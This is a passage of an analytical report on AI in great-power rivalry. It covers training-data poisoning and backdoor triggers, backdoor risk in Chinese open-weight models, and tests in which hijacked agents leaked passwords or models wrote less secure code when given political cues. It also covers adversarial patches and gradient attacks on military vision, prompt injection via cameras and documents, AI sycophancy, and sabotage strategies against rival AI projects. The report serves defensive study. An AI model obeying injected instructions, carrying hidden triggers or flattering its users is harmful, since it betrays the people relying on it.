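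The two explanations are also compatible. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats data voids and deliberate seeding as separate causes, but a propagandist could exploit a void or create one by inventing a story that nobody else has covered. The laboratory experiments suggest why this might work. If a trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, no other text competes with it, and the same is true of a claim about an event that only one network has reported. Claims about the main events of the war in Ukraine, however, compete with a huge amount of other reporting.

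Neither set of chatbot tests shows that Pravda's articles changed any model's weights, because the chatbots could search the web while answering. Operators can block a bad site from those searches without retraining the model. DFRLab looked for evidence of the more lasting effect, a change to the weights, in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly release has about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up 0.002 percent of it. 40,000 pages is still far more than 250, though propaganda articles are not identical examples built around one trigger.

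Propaganda in the archive may not affect the models trained on it. DFRLab gave a large open-weight model from Meta the opening sentences of known propaganda articles and checked whether it continued them word for word. It came close with an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had copied at least 17 times. But the researchers couldn't get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. For most articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, Common Crawl saved only empty pages because the firms' websites load the text with a script that it doesn't run.

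The model finished training before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the test couldn't show whether they have influenced newer models. And a model that can complete an article from its first sentence won't necessarily present the article's claims as true when a user asks about them.

### What do companies risk by using a rival's models?

A state can corrupt a rival's AI without poisoning its training data if the rival's companies adopt models trained under the state's jurisdiction. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairs compared these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress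 later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

The committees examined three companies in detail. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimates that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months. In March, Anysphere released a coding model called Composer 2 and only later disclosed that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). Until then, customers could have been using a Chinese model without knowing it.

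The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A maker of network equipment can update and maintain its products for years, but the developer of a downloaded model has no connection to the copy, can't switch it off and doesn't receive its users' data. The committees accept that Airbnb greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China by running its models on servers in the United States. The remaining danger is a backdoor in the weights, which would work just as well on an American server. A model is also harder to trace than a radio mast, because companies can rename it and build it into other products.

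Companies that use Chinese models may also depend on China for future ones. House Homeland Security Committee investigators note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. China could withhold future models this way, but not the ones companies have already downloaded.

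The chairs want the government to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open-weight alternatives. They also recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Such a list would have revealed the origin of Composer 2, but it couldn't show whether a model is safe.

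CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, has found weaknesses in some Chinese models. It built agents on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time and planted malicious instructions in the material they worked on. The agents were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models, and in a simulated environment they sent phishing emails and leaked passwords. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

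This weakness varies between Chinese models. NIST found that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, may be more resistant to such attacks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. The differences could come from how much effort each developer puts into security. It would also be odd for a state to plant a weakness that any criminal can exploit, including against Chinese users.

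Censorship is different because China states its intent publicly. Its regulations require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. An American company using a Chinese model may see less censorship, depending on the model and the language. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

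### Do Chinese models write worse code for some customers?

In April 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, one of the two committee chairs, told Jones that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". The most specific public evidence for something like this comes from tests of whether political words affect the quality of code. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied only the description of the customer. Without a description, 19 percent of the programs had serious security flaws. When the customer was described as running an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 percent did.

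CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each of 121 descriptions, so this result means 68 flawed programs instead of about 48. It also found statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. Luck might produce one gap of that size among so many comparisons, but it is a much less likely explanation for a pattern that follows China's political taboos so closely. The testers graded the programs with another language model, whose judgments about which ones were vulnerable matched a human's in 91 percent of the cases they checked.

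CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested the flaws were an accidental side effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave in one narrow way changes its behaviour elsewhere. A model that has learned to treat Falun Gong as bad may produce bad work when the name comes up. Six days later, the Washington think tank FDD summarised the study in a brief titled *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), but the study doesn't support the suggestion of intent.

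In 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a customer closer to American concerns. According to Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?*, telling the models that they were working for a US federal agency changed the amount of vulnerable code as follows:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
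| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% |

The result for Qwen is worrying for any agency that uses it, whatever the cause, but the study has weaknesses. Because the models often refused, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs. If a model refuses different tasks for different customers, the programs left to compare may not be equally difficult. The appendix also says the Chinese models refused every task that involved acting against China, but its chart shows that no model refused more than 80 percent of them. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services to the US government, so it may benefit from the alarm.

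The Chinese models differed, with Kimi showing no change and DeepSeek hardly any, which makes a common order from Beijing less likely. "US federal agency" would be a poor secret trigger because it is so obvious that testers would try it first. Booz Allen says the models did not generate backdoors. The Chinese companies did not respond to questions from Fox News.

As of August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), which summarises reporting by Viola Zhou of Rest of World. The lack of a documented backdoor is reassuring only to the extent that testers would be likely to find one.

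### Can anyone find a backdoor?

Security teams normally look for malicious code by examining the program, but a backdoor in a model's weights has no line of code that describes the hidden behaviour. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, warns that such a backdoor may be impossible to detect with ordinary code review or security tests if teams don't know what they are looking for.

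Guessing the trigger is also impractical. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^15 possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years. Near misses don't help much either. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, poisoned models usually behaved normally when given a phrase that resembled the trigger.

A tester who has the weights can search more cleverly, using them to look for short phrases that push a language model towards a harmful output, much as Lohn calculated which pixels to change to get a triceratops. But the tester has to decide which output to look for. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but a slightly weaker password check in one program out of thousands looks like an ordinary mistake.

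Repeated tests can reveal a behaviour that appears only some of the time, if the tester has guessed what triggers it. By a standard statistical calculation, a tester would need about 400 programs with the trigger and 400 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of flawed programs from 19 to 27 percent. Booz Allen says most companies run each test only once before accepting a model.

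Developers can also try to remove poisoned text before training. DFRLab recommends auditing Common Crawl and filtering out known propaganda sites. Filtering works against a network that researchers have already identified, but less well against a few hundred inconspicuous pages. It can't completely rule out a backdoor, because other researchers have made a model learn a chosen response that never appeared in its training text.

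Further training can weaken a backdoor. DFRLab writes that only a complete and very expensive retraining can remove poison from a model, but the experiments it relies on don't support this. When Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned models on clean text, the trigger gradually worked less often, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether it has stopped working.

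These limits are a reason to restrict what a model can do as well as inspect it. A company can check generated code as if a stranger had written it, and keep an untrusted model away from passwords and critical systems. Just Security argues for testing standards that would cover backdoors and hijacking. It also points out that the risk is hard to confine to unimportant uses, because code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor.

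### Why poisoning is awkward for a state

Developers in the United States and China start with much the same web data, so a state that poisons it may harm its own companies. A secret trigger limits the damage until someone discovers it, after which anyone can use it against either side. Propaganda doesn't have this problem, because a government is usually happy for its own country's chatbots to repeat its claims. This may be one reason the suspected attempts so far involve propaganda.

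The attacker also can't see which pages a developer keeps, and may wait a year or more for a model trained on them. To find out whether the backdoor works, the attacker has to try the trigger, which leaves a record with the company that runs the model. An outsider normally can't try it on a model inside a closed military network. By contrast, an army that deceives a system already in the field can at least watch how it reacts.

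Sabotage often has to work at a particular moment, such as the start of a war. A backdoor planted in a model today may fade during later training, or disappear when the victim replaces the model a few months later. A government that based a military plan on one would be taking a considerable risk.

Hiding a backdoor in an open-weight model gives the attacker much more control, because the attacker's own engineers run the training and can test the result before release. But anyone who downloads the model has a permanent copy of the evidence. If researchers found a backdoor in one Chinese model, foreign customers would probably distrust all Chinese models, which would damage the export strategy that the House committees describe.

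Despite these problems, an intelligence agency could treat poisoning as a gamble. It is deniable, and a few hundred web pages cost so little that the agency could accept most attempts failing. An agency that wanted better odds could target the contractors who supply expert-written examples to a single developer. The poison would then reach only that developer, and fewer clean examples would dilute it. The breach of Mercor shows that outsiders can get into such a contractor's systems.

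In their September advisory, American agencies suggested that AI companies secretly alter the answers they give to confirmed copiers. This may be the most precisely targeted form of poisoning, because the company knows who will receive the altered answers and doesn't have to spoil anyone else's training data.

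## Can an army fool its opponent's AI?

An army that can't reach its opponent's training data can wait until the AI system is in service and change what its cameras, radars and microphones pick up. Researchers do this with evasion attacks, calculating changes that will make a particular model fail. Soldiers have used camouflage, decoys and jamming for much longer, and these can mislead machines too. An army needs to know whether calculation adds much to these older methods.

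### How do tiny changes produce a large error?

Suppose a model f correctly gives a picture x the label y. The attacker looks for a change to the picture, δ, that makes the model's error, L, as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

Here δ_i is the change to pixel i, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. If ε is small enough, a person won't notice the difference.

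A very simple model shows why this works. It takes a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, so it has 10,000 inputs, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "tank" and a negative one means "no tank". The weights average 0.05 in size, and some are negative. The attacker may shift each pixel by 0.01, which is about two and a half steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. To hide a tank, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and lightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.0005 on average, but all 10,000 push in the same direction:

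10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

If the score was 2 before the attack, it is now −3. The model's confidence that it sees a tank drops from 88 percent to less than 5 percent under the usual formula for converting scores to probabilities.

Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because most of the shifts would cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.05, random shifts of 0.01 up or down would typically move the score by about 0.05, a hundredth as much as deliberately chosen shifts. A model can therefore handle grainy pictures well and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise.

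Neural networks are more complicated, but for small changes they behave roughly like this simple model. In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker uses the weights to calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the error, then shifts every pixel by ε in that direction. Lohn's triceratops came from the same kind of calculation, aimed at one particular wrong label. An attacker who doesn't have the weights can train a substitute model and attack that instead. The altered picture often fools the real model too, because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns.

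### What changes outside the laboratory?

To adjust every pixel in a drone's camera image, an enemy would have to break into the drone's systems. From outside, it can only change what the camera sees, for example by fixing a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, to a vehicle. In the simple model, a patch that covers 1 percent of the picture affects 100 pixels. Shifting those pixels by 0.01 would move the score by only 0.05. To move the score by 5, the patch would have to shift each pixel by 1, the whole distance from black to white. This helps explain why patches tend to be bold, colourful patterns that any person would notice.

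The view also keeps changing as the drone moves and the light shifts. Patch designers simulate many distances, angles and lighting conditions, and choose the pattern that causes the most error on average. Researchers used this approach in 2018 to 3D-print a turtle that an image classifier labeled a rifle. But a pattern designed for many conditions usually works less well in any one of them, and designers can't simulate weather or terrain they haven't thought of. Distance is especially hard to overcome because each time it doubles, the patch fills a quarter as many pixels, until the camera can no longer resolve the pattern.

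An army may also use several kinds of sensor. A printed pattern that confuses a camera has no effect on a radar, so the enemy needs a separate trick for each sensor. It has to make them all work at the same time, usually without a copy of any of the AI models it is trying to fool.

### What did RAND find when it tried?

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of the risk to the US military, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested how much these obstacles matter. In their scenario, American forces (Blue) use aerial cameras, radar images and intercepted communications to search for a valuable asset that the enemy (Red) wants to keep hidden. Blue has too much data for people to examine, so AI systems sort through it and people review the detections.

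The researchers first measured how much Red needs to know about Blue's model. They trained a small image classifier to 73 percent accuracy on a standard set of images in ten categories, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method.

| What Red knows about Blue's model | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
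| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Guessing at random would give 10 percent accuracy, so Blue's classifier was nearly useless even when Red knew neither its design nor its training data. Keeping these secret raised its accuracy by only ten percentage points. But the test favored Red, because Red could alter every pixel digitally. The pictures were also tiny and very similar, so Red could easily train a good substitute. A secret military model trained on secret images would probably be much harder to imitate.

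For a more realistic test, the researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They put printed patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route, and gave Red perfect knowledge of the three models that Blue used to find vehicles. When they added the patches to images digitally, the detection rate fell almost to zero. The printed patches confused the models at about 100 feet, where they made one Jeep look like two objects, but stopped working above that height because the camera couldn't resolve the pattern.

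A patch seen from a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet has to be 250 times as wide as one seen from 100 feet to look the same size to the same camera. A longer lens would reduce the difference, but Zhang and colleagues still concluded that Red might need patches at least as big as football fields. Patches that big could only protect something that stays in one place.

They also calculated that even a patch that worked 99 percent of the time wouldn't hide a moving vehicle from video. At 30 frames a second, Blue's model would still recognise the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to track it. The calculation assumes that errors in one frame are unrelated to errors in the next. But consecutive frames look almost identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in many that follow, and the vehicle could disappear for longer than this suggests.

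Against radar, the researchers simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. A model's score for finding and identifying the vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100 when foot-wide reflectors were placed on them. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. The score recovered to 56 after the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors. Red would also have drawn attention to the vehicles, since a bright spot on a radar image usually means a man-made object.

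The sound tests directly compared calculated and crude methods. One calculated attack, which adds noise too faint for a listener to notice, made a transcription program render "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". The researchers then used Mandarin recordings to test this attack, and three simple alterations that can be made without knowledge of the model, against a program that identifies speakers.

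| Alteration | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate, which discards some of the detail in a recording, worked best by far. A reduction of only 10 percent did significant damage that a human listener couldn't hear. The calculated noise was at a slight disadvantage in this comparison, because its inventors designed it to fool transcription rather than speaker identification. Static is a bigger obstacle to its military use. When the researchers sent recordings over a radio, static made the transcription program fail on altered and unaltered recordings alike. Other researchers have since developed attacks that work through a loudspeaker and without access to the model, with success rates of 70 to 100 percent, though mostly in quiet rooms with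 the microphone next to the loudspeaker.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects are less dangerous to the American military than academic research implies, and that an attacker often has cheaper and better options. They did not study decoys, or attacks by someone already inside the defender's network. Their conclusion therefore has little bearing on attempts to make the defender see things that aren't there, which is the approach Chinese military writers describe most vividly.

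### How does China plan to fight an opponent's AI?

Chinese military writers were thinking about how to fool an opponent's AI well before the current generation of AI. An April article in PLA Daily (2021), the Chinese military's newspaper, described how the Allies misled Germany before the Normandy landings. They sent two reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area for every one they sent to Normandy, and kept the same ratio for targets bombed and tons of bombs dropped. The Germans' data were accurate but led them to expect the landings in the wrong place. The newspaper predicted that such deception would come to target machines as well as people.

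By 2025 the idea had become more systematic. According to Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, an article for the news site Defense One, PLA Daily argued that May that the surest way to defeat an opponent's AI is to attack its data, algorithms and computing power together:

- **Data.** Troops feed false information to the opponent's sensors. They can use coatings and emitters to give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual profile of another, or even imitate its engine vibration. This category also includes planting corrupted examples in training data.
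- **Algorithms.** Specialists exploit weaknesses in the models with specially designed inputs, or manoeuvre in ways the models haven't learned to expect.
- **Computing power.** Forces strike data centres and communications links, or flood the area with electromagnetic noise so that the opponent's computers waste their capacity on it.

Attacking all three could help an army fool an opponent that has multiple sensors. An opponent who suspects its cameras are showing decoys will want to check with radar or send a drone, and jamming makes both harder. Lyle Goldstein of the think tank Defense Priorities told the South China Morning Post (*How China's military might use anti-AI tactics*, 2025) that the PLA had been moving swiftly towards such tactics, and pointed to the war in Ukraine as one of its "wake-up calls".

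Singer and Graham also describe an exercise at Zhurihe, a large training ground in the Gobi Desert. In Chinese exercises, Red is the home side and Blue plays the enemy. Red's commander had filled the range with decoy guns and with devices that imitated the signatures of troops and units. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook these for Red's artillery, and Blue opened fire at night and seemed to destroy it in waves. The firing gave away Blue's positions. When Blue's guns began to move to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers stopped the action and announced that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units.

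The story comes from Chinese military media, which have an interest in showing clever commanders and modern training. The account doesn't identify Blue's targeting software or explain how much its officers relied on it, and nobody reran the battle without it. Dummy guns have also fooled artillery officers who weren't using computers, so it's unclear how much the AI mattered.

Another Chinese unit, an air force drone regiment, mixed real and fake targets in its drills in August 2023 so that its operators would learn to tell them apart. Chinese companies advertise camouflage that works against radar, heat sensors and cameras at once, and inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. All this shows that the PLA takes the subject seriously. But its doctrine only sets out its aims, and the companies are trying to sell their products, so the evidence doesn't show that Chinese forces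 could deceive American systems in a war.

Chinese experts also worry about their own side's AI. PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on large amounts of data remain fragile when someone poisons the data. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* examined 58 journal articles written between 2016 and 2020 by Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics, who expected AI to improve the detection and striking of targets but feared that relying on it would expose China to evasion attacks. A later CSET study found Chinese experts worried about AI's trustworthiness, military data, advanced sensors and weak testing practices. An army with poor testing may not find out that an opponent can fool its systems until a war has started.

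### What has the United States done about it?

In an opinion article for C4ISRNET, a defence news site, the American information-warfare specialist Chuck de Caro called for a doctrine of "AI counter measures" against China, modelled on the strips of aluminium foil that British bombers dropped in the Second World War to fill German radar screens with false echoes. To confuse a language model in the same way, de Caro suggests giving secret weapons ambiguous names, so that Chinese analysts searching for a new fighter aircraft find thousands of irrelevant results. This might defeat a keyword search, but a language model also uses the surrounding words, and can easily tell an aircraft from a celebrity with the same name. The article's proposal to burn out a drone's chips with microwaves is more practical, because it works on any electronics and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about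 the AI.

The public programmes of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, concentrate on finding weaknesses in American systems. In 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme on defences against evasion attacks and other deception. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes GARD's work on evaluating attacks on vision and autonomy systems. According to the paper, armies need this work because testing a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it will behave when an enemy interferes with it.

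GARD did not establish whether the attacks would work in battle, so DARPA started a second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), to find out. In March 2025 its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told prospective contractors that attacks of this kind "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" (Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*). DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explained that researchers had mostly worked in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the models' inner workings. The story from Zhurihe is consistent with this, because DARPA meant attacks that exploit weaknesses in machine learning, and a dummy gun can work without them.

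In SABER, a team of attackers, known as a red team, tries to lower the average speed of a ground vehicle that drives itself over rough terrain, and to make a drone fail on a reconnaissance or strike mission. The team can combine physical objects, calculated attacks, hacking and jamming. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model, when an enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors and the links that carry data between them.

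DARPA's plan scores the red team with this formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

For the vehicle, P is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale. The three θs are the factors' weights and add up to one. A higher R means a better attack, and the goal is to raise R by 40 percent over nine months. Including cost is sensible because an expensive attack has to compete with a cheap decoy. Suppose the weights are equal and an attack halves the vehicle's speed, with T and C both at 0.5. R is then 2. With the same weights, doing nothing would score 3, because T and C would be zero and the vehicle would keep its normal speed. DARPA's plan includes a feasibility limit that may exclude such cases, but the example shows how much the score depends on the choice of θs.

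DARPA had not announced any results by early December 2026. It awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates the award to 1 February. If the 24-month programme began then, the vehicle tests will finish around the end of February 2027 and the drone tests in November 2027. Some of the work is classified, so the most important findings may never become public.

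America's AI Action Plan, as quoted by DARPA (2026), has since called for a DARPA-led programme on AI's resistance to attack, among other subjects. In June 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced a research plan, written with the National Science Foundation, for problems that AI companies neglect because solving them has no immediate commercial use.

### Do cheap tricks work better than calculated ones?

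A calculated pattern hides a tank from the model, but a soldier who looks at the same picture sees a tank with a strange poster on it. A good decoy fools both the model and the soldier, so it still works when the opponent has a person check every target. Its maker also doesn't need to know which model the opponent uses, and the decoy keeps working when the opponent installs a new one.

The war in Ukraine offers much better evidence for the cheap methods. In August 2022 the Washington Post cited a Ukrainian official who said that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, each costing far more than a decoy. But Russian drones had sent pictures of the decoys to people, who acted on them, so the episode shows that decoys work in a modern war, not that they fool AI.

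In a case closer to evasion, Russia has laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Few of the pictures used to train such models show aircraft like this. The method requires no calculation, and the tyres are visible from much farther away than the fine pattern of a patch. An opponent can respond by adding pictures of tyre-covered bombers to its training data.

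Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and armies have responded by giving drones software that can finish the mission alone. Bastian describes this as continuing work in the United States, and SABER's drone exercise assumes that enemy jamming has removed human control. Successful jamming has made it more useful to know how to fool a model, because once a drone no longer needs the link, the defender has to deceive its camera or destroy the drone.

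Calculated attacks could still be worthwhile in some cases. A fixed site such as a bunker has room for a very large pattern, and a small drone that flies close to its target may see a patch clearly. Captured equipment could also give the attacker the exact model to practise on. But using a pattern too often would risk revealing it, and Zhang and colleagues note that the defender can easily retrain a model against a specific trick after discovering it.

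### Can an enemy mislead systems that read and advise?

Newer military systems that use vision-language models can describe a scene or plan a robot's actions in it, as well as pick out vehicles. These models accept both pictures and text, and also read any words in the pictures. This creates another weakness, prompt injection through a camera. An enemy could paint a misleading label on a vehicle, or instructions on a wall, and the model might act on them.

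*RedPhys* (2026) presents a research platform for testing such models. It argues that most existing tests check whether a chatbot will produce harmful text, whereas a model that controls a machine can fail by predicting the wrong action or wrongly judging that it has finished a task. The software examines each scene, identifies what an attacker might want to achieve there, and generates altered pictures or misleading text to try against the model and its defences. A model's failure on altered images would not show that the attack could overcome the distance and weather that defeated RAND's patches.

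Armed forces already use language models to help make decisions. During an exercise in Morocco in May 2026, an American officer told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that a targeting decision had taken three minutes, when it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. The system, Maven, used Anthropic's Claude to let staff question large amounts of battlefield data in plain English. A person approved the target. If such a system processes captured documents or intercepted messages, the enemy has written some of the text the model reads. Researchers have hidden instructions in a document that made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account, according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's agents showed how much the risk can vary between models.

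Published military tests have concentrated on speed and quality. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, AI tools produced battle plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were workable (DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*). The Air Force did not report trying to mislead the tools with false information. An AI tool that assumes its data are correct might do worse than a slower human who suspects a trick when the enemy leaves its guns in the open.

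Intelligence agencies face the same difficulty when they use AI to read public sources. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the PLA is probably using DeepSeek's models for intelligence work and probably worries about foreign agencies using generative AI to produce convincing fakes for its analysts to find.

### How can the defences fail?

Combining several sensors is the most obvious defence, but the army has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose it has three sensors, and the enemy either disguises a real target or sets up a decoy. Either trick fools each sensor one time in five, independently of the others.

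| Rule for reporting a target | Misses a disguised target | Accepts a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three must agree | 48.8% | 0.8% |

An army determined not to overlook a real target will therefore shoot at a lot of decoys. The numbers are invented, and they are too optimistic because sensors don't always fail independently. If a decoy has the right shape, gives off heat and reflects radar, all three sensors may register it as a real target, and then no voting rule will screen it out.

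Zhang and colleagues use an accident to show that sensors can work together badly even without an enemy. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The researchers recommend that a system keep track of each object over time, even while the object's classification is uncertain.

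Retraining can fix a weakness quickly once someone has found it. RAND estimated that software updates take hours, while training people in new tactics takes weeks. Noticing the attack may take longer than fixing the weakness, since a successful disguise leaves no sign that the model missed anything. A decoy is easier to discover because troops eventually see the wreckage, and pictures of it can go into the next round of training.

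Red teams try to find an AI system's weaknesses before the enemy does, but they can find only those they think of and have time to test. Their results also go out of date when engineers change the model or a sensor, or when the army moves from desert to forest. The team's knowledge is dangerous if it leaks, because an enemy could use a list of what fools the system. That knowledge can also help the army attack, since a team that has learned to defeat American drones will have a good idea of how to defeat similar Chinese ones.

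Both countries say that people should make the final decision. A person can easily spot a printed patch, but only by looking at the original picture. An officer who sees only a dot labelled "artillery, 94 percent" on a map cannot check it independently, and has less time to ask for another look when a decision takes three minutes instead of two hours. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, warns that opaque recommendations from AI systems can bias a decision-maker towards acting. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that military AI creates more room for human error but no new kinds of vulnerability. That fits decoys, which also fool people, better than it fits calculated patterns, such as the one on a turtle's shell that made an AI mistake it for a rifle but would not fool a human lookout.

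The PLA has noticed the same problem. In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology, and recommended exercises in which they practise recognising and overruling bad advice. In 2026 it warned about AI sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, according to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. If an enemy staged a deception that fit what a commander already believed, as the Allies did when they bombed Calais, the commander and the model could reinforce each other's mistake.

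Training officers to doubt the machine has its own drawback. In RAND's scenario, Red could also use decoys to produce so many false alarms that Blue's reviewers can't keep up and start to ignore the system. Red would then have defeated Blue's AI without hiding anything from it, and Blue's people would again have more images to search than they can examine.

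## Would threats of sabotage restrain a rival or start a war?

An army can deceive a rival's AI system in the field only after the rival has built it. A state that feared what its rival was about to build could attack the project itself. Some strategists think credible threats to do this would keep both sides from seeking dominance, but their critics think the threats could start a war.

### The case for mutual sabotage

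Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made the best-known case for such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself.

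The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it and kept control of it might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If the state lost control, everyone would be in danger, including its allies. Rivals therefore have reason to fear any project to build it either way, and promises of peaceful use won't reassure them.

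The next premise is that rivals can see such a project coming and can disable it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, point out that frontier developers need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They add that most laboratories have lax security and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A state that sees a threat to its survival and can stop it will probably act. Each side knows this, so each should hold back from projects that would provoke an attack.

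Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks in order of escalation. A state begins by spying to find out what its rival is building. It can then interfere covertly, for example by getting an insider to tamper with training data or hacking the training process so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected. If that fails, it can launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival several chances to back down.

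The proposal also includes steps to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and accept inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a chatbot. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects too heavily, because a rival who can no longer disable a project by milder means may turn to harsher ones.

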